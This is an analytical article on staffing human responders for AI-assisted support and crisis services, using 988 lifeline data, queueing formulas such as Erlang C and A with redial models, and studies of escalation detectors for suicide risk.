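Demand can vary by season as well as by hour. Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, tracked calls to Nevada's centres from January to November 2025. Calls peaked in July at 4,295, 12% above the monthly average. Average conversation length also peaked that month, at 21.6 minutes, 21% above the average. If centres answered a typical share of calls, July required about 36% more talk time than an average month, three times the percentage increase in calls. One year of data can't show whether this happens every summer, but the difference is a good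 reason to forecast hours of work as well as numbers of people.

### Growth and publicity on the 988 lifeline

The US 988 lifeline received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, according to GAO. From the first month to the last, calls rose 87%, from 245,905 to 460,264. Texts rose 260%, from 33,279 to 119,747, and chats rose 23%, from 75,441 to 92,936. Combined volume rose about 90%. Growth continued after that but seems to have slowed. KFF puts volume in March 2026 nearly 50% above two years earlier, which implies growth of roughly 30% in the first of those years, compared with 15% in the second.

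Phone service held up through all of this. The answer rate for calls rose from 83% to 90%, and the average time to answer stayed between 31 and 39 seconds. Demand took three years to nearly double, and centres received extra federal and state money, so they had time to hire. Answer rates varied widely by state, though. In September 2025, they ranged from about 57% in one state to 100% in another.

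Texts and chats went differently in the summer of 2024. The table uses GAO's monthly data.

| 2024 | Texts | Texts answered | Average time to answer | Chats | Chats answered | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 98,393 | 97% | 3 min 55 s | 59,568 | 83% | 3 min 14 s |
| June | 139,658 | 83% | 12 min 47 s | 54,352 | 71% | 3 min 30 s |
| July | 155,457 | 82% | 12 min 5 s | 52,994 | 70% | 3 min 5 s |
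| August | 105,820 | 96% | 3 min 30 s | 46,749 | 85% | 1 min 41 s |

Texts rose 42% in a month, and the time to answer them more than tripled. Nearly 51,000 people's texts went unanswered in June and July, compared with about 3,100 in May. Officials told GAO that outside advertising campaigns were the main cause, along with improvements to the text and chat systems.

They also said that chat volume had jumped, but the monthly counts show that it fell. The chat answer rate still dropped 12 points in June, probably because some counsellors handle both chats and texts, so a surge in texts took staff away from people waiting to chat. The average wait for a chat barely changed because it leaves out everyone who gave up. The answer rate for calls was 88% in both months.

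Text conversations also take much longer than calls. In September 2025, calls averaged 14 minutes, chats 30 and texts 53. Counsellors can handle more than one text conversation at once, but an extra text still tends to take more staff time than an extra call. Longer conversations can strain a service even without a spike in numbers. In September 2025 the lifeline received fewer texts than in June 2024, yet people waited 9 minutes and 8 seconds on average, and the answer rate for chats dropped to 77%. Officials blamed both longer conversations and more texts.

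Changing how people enter a service can raise demand, just as advertising can. Chats jumped 79% between August and September 2024, and answer rates on the lifeline's service for LGBTQ+ young people fell that autumn. Officials attributed the fall to a shorter questionnaire before each chat, which meant that fewer people gave up before reaching the queue. The change was a good one, but it needed more counsellors on the day it went live. An AI that is easier to talk to, or that offers a human more readily, will also increase demand for human responders.

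Surges caused by an advertising campaign or a software release are avoidable, because somebody chooses the date. The service can ask for notice, spread a campaign over several weeks, or release a change to a tenth of users first and measure how many more of them reach the queue. The lifeline's administrator has given centres a dashboard, generally updated daily, that compares their staffing plans with forecast calls. When GAO reported, the dashboard did not yet forecast texts and chats, where the surge had happened.

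### Disasters and high-profile deaths

Officials in ten of the eleven states and territories GAO interviewed named other causes of rising demand, such as natural disasters, high-profile suicides and public health emergencies. Nobody can forecast when these events will happen. A service can estimate the size and length of the resulting surges from earlier ones, but only if it keeps hourly records. A day with three times the usual contacts adds two normal days' worth to the monthly total, an increase of about 7%, which looks like ordinary growth.

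In a small service, a few people can cause a surge. Monthly calls to 988's videophone line for deaf and hard-of-hearing people ranged from 496 to 7,086, and officials linked part of the 2024 increase to people who called very often. Forecasts for small language or specialist teams need much wider margins than forecasts for the whole service.

### A fault in the AI

An AI fault is the hardest surge to plan for, because all three numbers can rise together. Suppose a benefits office changes a rule and its AI keeps explaining the old one. Confused claimants raise contacts from 1,000 to 1,200 an hour. People hear that the AI is wrong, so 3% ask for a person at once instead of 2%, which makes 36 an hour. The AI escalates 6.2% of the others instead of 4.1%, which adds 72. The total is 108 an hour, 80% above normal, though contacts have risen by only 20%. The team can handle 72, so the queue grows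 by 36 people each hour.

Averages also hide these bad hours. If one hour in ten looked like that and the others were normal, the average would be about 65 people an hour, and 24 responders would seem to be enough. The planner should forecast bad hours separately and estimate how many people would need a responder if contacts and the escalated share peaked together. An outage that takes the AI offline could send all 1,000 people an hour to a team that can handle 72.

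A fault can also shorten the queue when it should grow. If an update makes the AI worse at noticing danger, it escalates fewer people, and the following week's forecast falls too. Past escalations count only the people the AI passed on, who may be far fewer than those who needed a human. That gap seems to be large in general-purpose chatbots. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help.

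### Chatbots as a source of referrals

If chatbots began to refer people more reliably, crisis lines would receive many of them. OpenAI's most recent published estimate of how many users may be suicidal appears to date from October 2025. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reported the company's estimate that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.15%, send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

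If ChatGPT referred a tenth of these 1.2 million people to 988 each week and every one contacted it once, 988 would receive 120,000 more contacts a week, or about 514,000 in a 30-day month. In September 2025, 988 received 672,947 calls, texts and chats, so the referrals would add 76%.

That is far too high for the United States alone, because OpenAI's estimate covers the whole world. If a tenth of these users live in the US, they would add about 51,000 contacts a month, or 7.6%. If a fifth do, they would add about 103,000, or 15%. People who are already typing to a chatbot would probably text or chat with 988 rather than call, and 103,000 is nearly half of the texts and chats it received that September.

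Many people would ignore the referral. Among lifeline callers whom counsellors had referred for care, 42% followed up. At that rate, 988 would get about 43,000 extra contacts a month. In June 2024, a similar increase of 41,000 texts tripled the average wait, but the lifeline has more local text services now.

The real addition could be smaller, because OpenAI's count probably includes some of the same people week after week, and some already contact 988. It could also be larger, because the estimate is more than a year old and covers only one company's chatbot.

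Knowing when a surge will come may matter more than knowing its exact size. A company can change how its chatbot responds to distress for every user in a single update. A crisis line that wasn't warned about the planned release would experience it as a surge like the one that follows a disaster. Sharing the date and a rough estimate of extra referrals would take the company very little effort.

Some referrals can go to someone other than a crisis line. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT alert someone the user trusts, which could reduce demand on responders. But Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that the feature may be difficult for someone in crisis to set up, so forecasters shouldn't count on it to reduce demand much yet.

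## Working out how many human responders are needed

A forecast gives the number of people who will reach the human queue each hour. Turning that into a headcount takes two steps. The first is to calculate the offered load, R = λ/μ, which is the number of people arriving per hour divided by the number one responder can handle per hour. In the running example, this is enough work to keep 20 responders busy. The second step is to add a margin for times when many people arrive close together.

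### The square-root rule

The standard margin grows with the square root of the load:

c ≈ R + β√R

In a team so large that nobody ever waits, R members would be busy on average. Because arrivals are random, the number busy would vary, with a standard deviation of √R. For a load of 20, that is about 4.5, so the number busy would usually lie between 15 and 25. The planner chooses β, the number of standard deviations that the margin covers. With 24 responders, the margin above the load is 4, so β is about 0.9.

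The table uses Erlang C to show what each choice of β buys at 60 escalations an hour.

| Responders | β | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Answered within 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.4 | 57% | 5.7 min | 54% |
| 24 | 0.9 | 30% | 1.5 min | 80% |
| 26 | 1.3 | 14% | 29 s | 92% |
| 27 | 1.6 | 10% | 16 s | 95% |
| 28 | 1.8 | 6% | 9 s | 97% |

Three more responders would therefore meet the urgent target of 95% within two minutes, even if the team took everyone in order of arrival. The planner can use the same β at other levels of demand. At 69 escalations an hour the load is 23, and 23 + 1.57 × √23 is 30.5, so the team needs 31. The exact formula also gives 31.

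The load also depends on when the AI escalates. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies Erlang C to escalations and concludes that teams can't set the escalation rule independently of staffing. If a more cautious AI escalated 7% of the 1,000 conversations instead of 6%, the team would need 31 responders instead of 27 to meet the urgent target.

The square-root rule also lets larger services run with fewer responders relative to their load. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, compare three ways to set the margin as a service grows. If the margin stays fixed, most people end up waiting. If it grows in proportion to the load, many staff sit idle. A square-root margin keeps the chance of waiting roughly constant while staff get busier. If the load in the running example grew tenfold to 200, the rule with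 β at 0.9 would give 213 responders, compared with 240 if staffing also grew tenfold.

The larger team saves staff but has less room for a surge. The team of 213 runs at 94% utilisation, so a 7% rise in demand takes it past capacity, while the team of 24 can absorb almost 20%. The staffing margin covers random bunching around a correct forecast but not a wrong forecast, and that risk grows in proportion to the load. A large service therefore needs a separate reserve for surges.

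### Why one team beats two

If a manager splits the 24 responders into two teams of 12, each with its own queue and half the arrivals, utilisation stays at 83% but the mean wait rises from 1.5 minutes to 4.5. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain that the wait rises because a responder in one team can sit idle while someone waits for the other. Getting the wait back below 1.5 minutes would take 14 people on each team, or 28 in all.

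Specialist teams have the same drawback. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, simulated bank call centres and found that reserving two staff for specialist calls made more callers hang up, because fewer staff were left to answer the other calls. A separate team still makes sense when the work needs a particular language or a clinical licence. Otherwise it is better to train most responders for most work and have them all take work from one queue.

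### Erlang A, and why an overloaded service can look healthy

Erlang C assumes that everyone waits until they are answered. Erlang A (the A stands for abandonment) adds one number, θ, the rate at which waiting people give up. If people are willing to wait ten minutes on average, θ is 6 per hour, and each person in the queue has roughly a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any minute.

Even a little abandonment shortens the queue a lot, because people leave when it is longest. With that patience, about 3% of people in the running example leave before a responder answers, and the mean wait falls from 1.5 minutes to about 20 seconds. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (Martinez Jordan and Stiber, 2024) cites a similar calculation for a busy call centre, where 3.1% abandonment cut the average time to answer from 8.8 seconds to 3.7.

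If demand rises by half, to 90 escalations an hour, the queue in Erlang C grows without limit. In Erlang A it settles at about three people, with a mean wait of 2.2 minutes, and 20 of the 90 people leave each hour without help. A manager who tracked only the average wait would see a mild slowdown and miss that the service was failing more than a fifth of the people who needed it.

The reason is a simple identity:

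share who abandon = θ × mean wait

The mean wait is only nine minutes even when nine in ten people give up, because the average includes the short waits of those who left. Martinez Jordan and Stiber found the same pattern when they simulated Seattle's 911 centre. As calls rose from 45.6 to 84.2 an hour, the average wait rose from 6.8 to 9.4 seconds, while the share of callers who gave up tripled from 9% to 27.3%.

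Erlang A requires an estimate of patience, meaning how long people will wait before hanging up. Averaging the waits of those who hung up gives too low a figure, because it leaves out everyone patient enough to get an answer. *To Wait or Not to Wait* (Li, Huang and Shen, 2018) explains how to correct this by dividing the number of people who hung up by the total time everybody spent waiting, including those whom staff answered. If 100 people wait a total of 500 minutes and 20 hang up, the rate is 0.04 a minute, which means an average patience of 25 minutes, even though the 20 who hung up might have waited only four minutes each. The paper also lets patience vary with the time of day and the time already spent waiting, so one figure for the whole day may be too crude.

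### When people who give up call again

Erlang A's other assumption is that people who hang up never come back. That may be roughly true of a shop, but people who need food benefits have nowhere else to go. Daw and colleagues built their model of Missouri's benefits call centres, the subject of *Holmes v. Knodell*, around the ways people return:

- Some who hang up call again within hours.
- Others try again after about nine working days, as do people who got through but had to find more documents.
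- People who win benefits must call again to renew them, every six months.

Only two groups leave for good: households that stop renewing, and people who hang up and never call back. The model uses the size of the second group as a measure of procedural denials.

The staff of an overloaded centre are always busy, so they finish a fixed number of cases a day. The number of people lost for good is then the number of new applicants minus the number of cases staff can finish, after allowing for renewals. People who hang up reduce the overall load only if they never return, because those who return join a later queue.

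Court documents supplied daily totals for four call centres between September 2021 and December 2023. Across the four centres, callers hung up in the queue on 54.5% of calls. At one centre with 52 staff, callers who got through had typically waited nearly two hours. That centre received about 2,930 calls a day, but Daw and colleagues estimated from a fitted model that only about 620 of these came from people calling for the first time. The split is uncertain because the records don't identify callers, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how often and how soon people called back.

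They then compared how many staff the two models prescribe to keep lost calls below 10%. Erlang A prescribed up to 84.6% fewer than the model with redials. That largest gap is misleading because it comes from a small centre where Erlang A prescribed 8 staff and the redial model 52. The figure of 52 is implausibly high, since the centre's 228 calls a day, at about 21 minutes each, amount to less than nine responders' worth of work. Daw and colleagues also built their estimates for overloaded centres, and this one wasn't overloaded. At the two centres that were, Erlang A prescribed 38.5% and 9.2% fewer staff. Those figures are the better guide, and even a 9.2% shortfall would matter to a team already short of people.

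The model also covers alternatives to hiring. Missouri thought it needed at least 150 more staff. Daw and colleagues estimate that the state could reach the same waits with no new staff if it cut handling time by 75% or had households renew once a year. With 50 more staff, halving handling time would be enough. Cutting handling time helps only if responders still solve the problem.

### A simple redial multiplier

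A planner can estimate the effect of redials without the full model. Ding, Remerova and colleagues (2013), in *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects*, treat callers as a steady flow, which ignores random bunching but works well for an overloaded team. Suppose 90 new people an hour need a human, 24 responders finish 72 conversations an hour, and every conversation solves the problem. If a share p of those who hang up call again, the total number of calls per hour, Λ, is

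Λ = 90 + p(Λ − 72), so Λ = (90 − 72p)/(1 − p)

| Share who call again | Calls per hour | Calls abandoned | People lost for good per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| 50% | 108 | 33% | 18 |
| 85% | 192 | 63% | 18 |

The last row uses the redial rate for dropped 911 calls, which Martinez Jordan and Stiber took from a US emergency-number association. How persistently people retry affects everything in the table except the last column. The team can help 72 people an hour, so 18 an hour go without help however often they try. If one in ten of those who got through came back with the problem unsolved, the team would be helping only 65 people an hour, and 25 would go without help.

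With β at 0.9, the service needs 35 responders for 90 new people an hour, because few people redial when the team answers nearly everyone. A planner who treated each of the 192 calls an hour in the log as a new person would ask for 71. Someone who looked at Erlang A's short average wait might conclude that 24 was nearly enough. The service has to count people as well as calls, which an AI that recognises returning users can do. The team will also need extra help at first to answer people still trying to get through from earlier days.

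### The work that AI leaves for people

As an AI improves, it resolves the easy cases first. Suppose that in the running example each of the 42 routine cases takes 15 minutes, and each of the 18 urgent and serious ones takes about 32. If a better AI resolves half of the routine cases, escalations fall by 35%, from 60 an hour to 39. The work falls by only 26%, from 20 hours to 14.75, because the average conversation now lasts nearly 23 minutes. A manager who cut the team in proportion to escalations would keep 16 responders, and the mean wait would rise from 1.5 minutes to 12. Keeping it at 1.5 minutes would take 19 responders.

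Siddiqui and Perera allow for this in their simulated banks by assuming that an AI voice agent leaves staff with calls up to 90 seconds longer. They also describe a real bank that misjudged how much work would remain for staff. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer service roles. The staff union reported rising call volumes, and the bank reversed the decision in August, acknowledging that it still needed the roles.

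Handling times also become less predictable, which lengthens the queue even if the average stays the same. For a single server, the mean wait is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × τ

where ρ is utilisation, τ is the mean handling time and v is the variance of handling times divided by the square of their mean. If every conversation took exactly the same time, v would be 0. Erlang C assumes that v is 1. For a team, a common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by the same middle factor, (1 + v)/2. If a few very long cases pushed v to 2.5, the 1.5-minute wait in the running example would become about 2.6 minutes with no change in the workload.

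### The variance wedge

Many services also use AI to draft answers that human responders check. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how this can shorten the average task but lengthen the wait, an effect they call the variance wedge. Drafts are quick to check, but responders miss some errors, which come back later as long repair jobs.

In the main example, a person working alone needs an hour per task, with little variation (v = 0.10). With AI, every task takes half an hour to check, and 15% come back for repairs. The mean falls to 0.85 hours, but v rises to 1.25. If 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, the formula gives a wait of about 50 minutes without AI and 60 minutes with it. Waits are shorter with AI once more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because near full utilisation the saved time matters more than the added variation.

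A surge often pushes the queue past that point, so the harder question is whether AI can rescue a team that is already overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo derive two conditions. AI-assisted cases must take less human time in total than unassisted ones, counting both checking and expected repairs. And enough cases must go through the AI:

x > (λτ_H − C)/(λ(τ_H − τ_A))

Here x is the share of cases that the AI assists, τ_H is the human time per case without AI, τ_A is the human time per case with AI, and C is the hours of human work available per hour.

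The surge to 90 people an hour brings 30 hours of work each hour to a team that can do 24. If checking a draft takes 10 minutes and 15% of cases come back for another 20, an AI-assisted case takes 13 minutes on average instead of 20, and the queue stabilises if the AI assists more than 57% of cases. If checking takes 12 minutes and 30% of cases come back for another 25, the average is 19.5 minutes. AI still saves time on each case, but even using it for every case saves less than one of the six hours the team is short, so the queue keeps growing. To stabilise the queue in this surge, an AI-assisted case has to take less than 16 minutes on average.

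The second scenario becomes more likely as the queue grows. Every minute of checking delays everyone in line, so a sensible responder checks fewer drafts when the line is long. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a shift towards riskier drafts raised the error risk above which a draft was worth checking from about 11% to 33%. More errors then go unnoticed and create more work later.

The model treats the whole team as one server and the AI's quality as fixed, and its numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure any real service. Its practical advice is still sound. Before a service counts on AI to replace staff in a surge, it should log all the human time each case takes, including later repairs, even those done by another department.

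### Reserve capacity

Scheduling enough responders all year to handle the worst hour would leave most of the team idle. A service can instead schedule a base team and call in extra people when a surge seems likely. If extra staff cost one and a half times as much per hour, scheduling one more base responder saves money only if the service would need that person on more than two-thirds of shifts. If extra staff cost three times as much, the threshold is one-third. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) describes an earlier rule for scheduling emergency nurses based on this cost comparison, then improves on it with simulation.

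The method produces a lookup table in advance, so a manager can find the number of extra staff needed as soon as the forecast for the shift arrives. In one example with average demand of 100, the table adds nobody when demand is below 122 and adds 14 people when it is above 156. Being able to call in extra staff saved less than 1% when demand varied little and waiting costs were low, but up to 18.6% when demand varied a lot and waiting costs were high. In a case study based on real hospital data, the method cost 8% to 13% less than a leading alternative. It assumes that the manager knows demand exactly just before the shift, which is optimistic.

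*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, by Hu, Chan and colleagues, reports a live trial in which the average forecast error was 13.4% at the first planning stage and 12.1% at the later one. Last-minute information added little in that department, but a crisis line may gain more from it, since a disaster or a faulty software release is visible within minutes. Despite the forecast errors, the system cut staffing costs by $162 an hour without slowing treatment. Columbia Business School's *AI driven nurse staffing can cut costs and maintain patient access* adds that the hospital relied less on extra shifts and travelling nurses.

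How quickly reserve responders start matters as much as how many there are. In the three-hour surge to 90 people an hour, six extra responders would stop the queue from growing. If they start within 15 minutes, the queue levels off at about five people, with a three-minute wait. If they take an hour, it levels off at 18 people, with a 12-minute wait. If nobody comes, the wait reaches 45 minutes by the end of the surge. The arrival times below are rough estimates, except the one for new recruits.

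| Reserve | Time to arrive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared backup team | Seconds to minutes | A surge that hits every member service at once |
| Cross-trained staff from another desk | Minutes, once they finish a task | The other desk's queue grows |
| On-call staff working from home | 15 minutes to an hour | Standby pay, and some won't respond |
| Trained volunteers | Hours to a day | Uncertain numbers, and skills that fade |
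| New recruits | Two to three months | Too slow for almost any surge |

Sharing a backup team between services is pooling on a larger scale. The team receives calls by overflow, which sends a contact to another team after a set wait. Ten services like the running example would each keep a margin of four responders, or 40 in all, but a single pooled margin would need only about 13 for the same chance of waiting. The smaller margin is enough only if the services get busy at different times. A national news story, or a fault in an AI model they all used, would raise demand at all ten at once.

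Cross-trained staff have a similar limit, which probably affected the 988 lifeline's chat service when texts surged in June 2024. Borrowing staff from a refund desk is safer because refunds can wait a day, but those staff can take only routine cases on a health or crisis line. Volunteers suit surges that last for days, such as the aftermath of a disaster, if they have trained beforehand.

French hospitals show the danger of having no step between normal staffing and an emergency plan. *Proactive On-call Scheduling during a Seasonal Epidemic* (2018) describes their "white plan", under which hospitals keep staff on after their shifts and gradually call in off-duty workers. The plan is so costly and disruptive that hospitals don't use it for seasonal epidemics, and staff work unplanned overtime instead. The study proposes on-call rotas for these moderate surges. A support service could do the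 same by deciding in advance how long the queue must get before on-call staff log in, without anyone having to declare an emergency.

The plan must also cover the hours after the surge. Yang and Shen's method scheduled 38 base staff for a shift that began with an empty department and 115 for one that began with 120 patients left over. If 54 people are still queuing when a shift ends, the next shift has to serve them too, and its forecast won't include them.

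### Testing the plan before a surge

The formulas handle one complication at a time, but a simulation can combine them by generating artificial callers and following each through the queue. Siddiqui and Perera's simulator is a good template. Each simulated caller has an arrival time, a handling time and a limit to their patience, and may call again after hanging up or after an unsolved call. Siddiqui and Perera estimated these from a bank's records for January to June 1999, then checked whether the simulator reproduced what happened at that bank from July to December and at a second bank. A simulator that fails this test on ordinary months can't be trusted to predict a bad one.

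They also replayed every staffing plan on the same simulated calls, so that no plan looked better just because it was tested on a quiet day. A support service should do this with each kind of surge it expects: a busy evening, a publicity campaign, a disaster and an AI fault. Arrivals in the disaster run should be clustered, as in Martinez Jordan and Stiber's model, where one incident sets off many calls. Seattle's centre averaged 57 calls an hour over a month but took 137 in its busiest hour.

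The planner should then raise demand step by step until the plan misses the urgent target, and repeat the run with longer conversations, more redials and on-call staff who arrive late. For every run, the planner should report abandonment and the number of people never helped alongside the average wait.

Asking a chatbot to predict the result is a poor substitute. Siddiqui and Perera had ten language models forecast the effects of changes at the simulated banks. On average, the models got the direction right but overstated the size of several effects. For example, they forecast that an AI voice agent would increase repeat calls about five times as much as it did in the simulation. That comparison depends on the simulator's assumptions about voice agents, which nobody has measured well, so a service should replace those assumptions with its own figures as soon as it has any.

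One run should model a complete AI outage. If all 1,000 people an hour went to the human queue at 20 minutes each, the service would need more than 330 responders. Even if most conversations took five minutes, it would need about 100. No reserve in the table could supply that many responders in time, so the outage plan has to specify which people the 24 responders will help.

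## Detecting who needs a human

Human responders can take only a small share of the people who contact the service, so it needs a detector to identify whom to pass on. The detector can miss someone who needs a human, or flag someone who doesn't and lengthen the queue for everyone else. Making it more cautious reduces misses but adds false alarms, which are hardest for the team to handle during a surge.

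### What can trigger an escalation

| Trigger | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks for a human | Needs no guesswork and respects the person's choice | Some people in trouble never ask |
| Fixed rules on topics or words | Staff can read, test and change the rules | Misses unlisted phrases and flags harmless ones |
| A risk classifier (software that estimates risk from the conversation) | Weighs many signs together | Depends on the cases it learned from |
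| The AI's own uncertainty | Catches hard cases that nobody listed | AI models often misjudge their own accuracy |
| Signs of frustration | Catches people who are about to give up | People disagree about what counts, and anger isn't danger |
| A human watching | Notices things that no rule covers | Takes staff away from the queue |

A request for a human is the easiest trigger to justify. In the running example, 20 of the 60 escalations an hour start with a request, and California's 15-minute limit starts when the person asks. But people who are ashamed, confused or very unwell may not ask, so a service that relies on requests alone will favour confident people.

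Fixed rules suit situations where staff already know the right response, such as a benefits deadline within days or any mention of suicide. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the British bank NatWest, which has an AI agent for customers reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate language model checks for signs that the automated chat should end, for example because the customer seems vulnerable, and directs the person to a better route, such as a specialist phone line. In tests, more than 90% of its handoffs were correct, and it caught more than 90% of the cases that called for one. The tests used prepared trigger phrases, so they show that the software follows its rules but not that the rules cover what real customers say.

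The AI's uncertainty is useful for cases that are difficult but not dangerous. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out the basic rule: the AI should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a human's time)/(cost of a wrong answer)

If a mistake costs four times as much as a human's time, the AI should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. In one study, eight language models received recorded decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, along with a hint about how accurate a simple prediction rule would be. The accuracy at which models switched from escalating to acting ranged from about 53% to over 90%, and varied widely even between models from the same company.

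Without the hint, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini put its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates for particular kinds of decision were up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. Telling the model how serious a mistake would be and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%.

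Newer models may give more accurate confidence estimates, but a service can check this by grouping conversations by the AI's stated confidence and having responders grade a sample of answers from each group. Even a perfectly calibrated AI would miss some people who need a human, because it can confidently give the correct refund date to a customer who is in despair.

Frustration is harder to measure. When Atreya and colleagues compared an automated judge with the bank's experts, the two agreed on 79% to 92% of yes-or-no ratings of qualities such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for frustration and empathy, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Software may also react too late, as it did in Alibaba's chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* found that human help there achieved much less once a customer's mood had worsened.

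Anger is also a poor sign of danger. *Feasibility of Mental Health Triage Call Priority Prediction Using Machine Learning* (Rana, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) notes that quietly spoken callers to an Australian mental health line were more often at risk of suicide than audibly angry ones. Frustration is a good reason to offer someone a human, but it is weak evidence that their case is urgent.

In the running example, having humans watch every AI conversation would take ten of the 24 responders. This assumes that a conversation lasts six minutes, which puts about 100 in progress at any moment, and that one person can follow ten at once. It makes more sense to have people watch only the conversations that another trigger has marked as doubtful.

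Most services will combine several triggers and escalate when any of them fires. Each added trigger catches more of the people who need help but also raises more false alarms, so its value depends on how many of each it adds.

### Why rare cases produce so many false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people who truly need a human that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who truly need a human, and it depends on the other two and on how common real cases are:

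positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here, s is sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all conversations in which someone needs a human.

Suppose that in 3 of the 1,000 conversations an hour someone is truly in danger. If the detector's sensitivity is 98%, it will catch nearly all three. If it also flags 0.3% of the other 997 people, that adds another three, so it flags about 6 people an hour, half of whom are in danger. These are the 6 people an hour whom the running example classes as urgent.

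If 3 out of 1,000 people are in danger, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate that flags all 3 will also flag about 20 people who are not in danger, so only 13% of its flags are right. Overall accuracy means very little here, because this detector classifies 98% of people correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would be right 99.7% of the time.

Seventeen extra people an hour would raise escalations from 60 to 77, more than the 72 the team can handle. With everything else unchanged, the queue would keep growing once the false-alarm rate passed about 1.5%. If a responder could rule out danger in five minutes, the extra 17 people would add only about 1.4 hours of work an hour, and utilisation would rise from 83% to 89%. However, responders may not be able to rule out danger that quickly when someone has mentioned suicide.

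A surge can make the detector's flags less reliable even if the detector hasn't changed. If a payment failure brings 500 extra people an hour, none of them in danger, the detector with a 0.3% false-alarm rate goes from 3 false alarms an hour to 4.5. With a 2% rate, false alarms go from 20 to 30. A disaster that leaves more people in real danger raises positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Planners should estimate the base rate separately for each kind of surge.

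### A telehealth detector from 2022

The best-documented detector in real use is several years old. Swaminathan, López and colleagues built it for Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, and described it in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (2023). Patients could message their care team about anything from appointments to medication, and some did so in a crisis. The detector screened these messages for signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and self-injury.

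The system first discarded any message that contained none of 275 listed words and phrases. A simple statistical model then scored the rest by the words they contained, and the system posted high-scoring messages to a channel that crisis specialists monitored. The team chose a low cut-off score because the clinicians, managers and data scientists involved had agreed that missing a crisis was 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

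In October 2022 the researchers tested the system on all 102,471 messages that patients sent, about one in 200 of which was a real crisis. Sensitivity was 0.98 and positive predictive value was 0.66, so the system flagged roughly 780 messages, or 25 a day, and about 265 of them were false alarms (about 0.26% of all messages). The word filter alone would have sent specialists 316 messages a day, about one in 18 of them a crisis.

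The median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist assessing it was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the system was introduced, the company's internal analysis had put the average response time for chat messages at over 9 hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very long delays can pull an average far above the median, but that can't explain all of a change from hours to minutes. Specialists usually looked at a flagged message within a minute. Most of the remaining delay came from the software, which ran only once every ten minutes.

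The sensitivity figure is uncertain, partly because nobody systematically checked the messages that the system had not flagged. The researchers counted 17 misses, all of them crises that other staff had noticed and reported, as company policy required. If just one in 1,000 of the unflagged messages was an unreported crisis, the system missed about 100 more, and sensitivity was nearer 81%. The paper also gives two counts of the crises that the word filter discarded, 4 and 28. With the larger count, sensitivity would be about 93%.

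An earlier test of the same system shows how much the choice of test cases matters. In that test of 481 messages, a third of them crises, the detector wrongly flagged 88% of the ordinary messages, compared with well under 1% in live use. Many of the ordinary messages in the test came from patients in the week before a crisis, so they were unusually hard to tell apart from crisis messages.

Current language models read whole conversations, so they should catch phrases the word list lacked, such as "tired of being alive". The two-stage design is still useful because the first stage can flag very liberally, as long as a more precise check follows before a human has to look.

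### Classifiers built on crisis conversations

Several research groups have trained software on conversations between people in crisis and counsellors. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a text service in Utah and neighbouring states. Counsellors had rated 14.7% of them as more than low risk. The best model caught 62% of these, and 60% of its flags matched the counsellors' ratings.

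Four reviewers then reread the conversations that the model had supposedly got wrong. They judged 15 of the 32 "missed" conversations to be low risk and found talk of suicide in 20 of the 33 "false alarms". So the counsellors, who often handle several conversations at once, probably made some of the errors. But the reviewers didn't reread any conversations where the model and the counsellor had agreed, so the exercise could only make the model look better and could not reveal people whom both had missed.

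*Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, November 2026) trained a model on conversations from a much larger service, the volunteer-staffed American Crisis Text Line, to predict which would end with a supervisor calling the emergency services. Of the 2,358 conversations in the test set, 206 ended that way. Positive predictive value, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was 0.52 after the first 28 messages and 0.62 by the end of the conversation, so most of the signal appeared early. It is hard to say how far this beats chance, because the paper gives the share of emergency cases as 9% in one place and 22% in another.

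The other 2,152 conversations were with people who had thoughts of suicide but no plan, means or timeframe. More importantly, Low and colleagues left out everyone in between, such as people with a plan whom the counsellor had managed to calm, because they wanted a clear contrast. Those people are the hardest to judge, and a real service would have to judge them every day. The test also left out people who weren't suicidal. To avoid the effects of the pandemic, it excluded all conversations from 2020 and 2021 too, although those years are the nearest thing in the data to a long surge.

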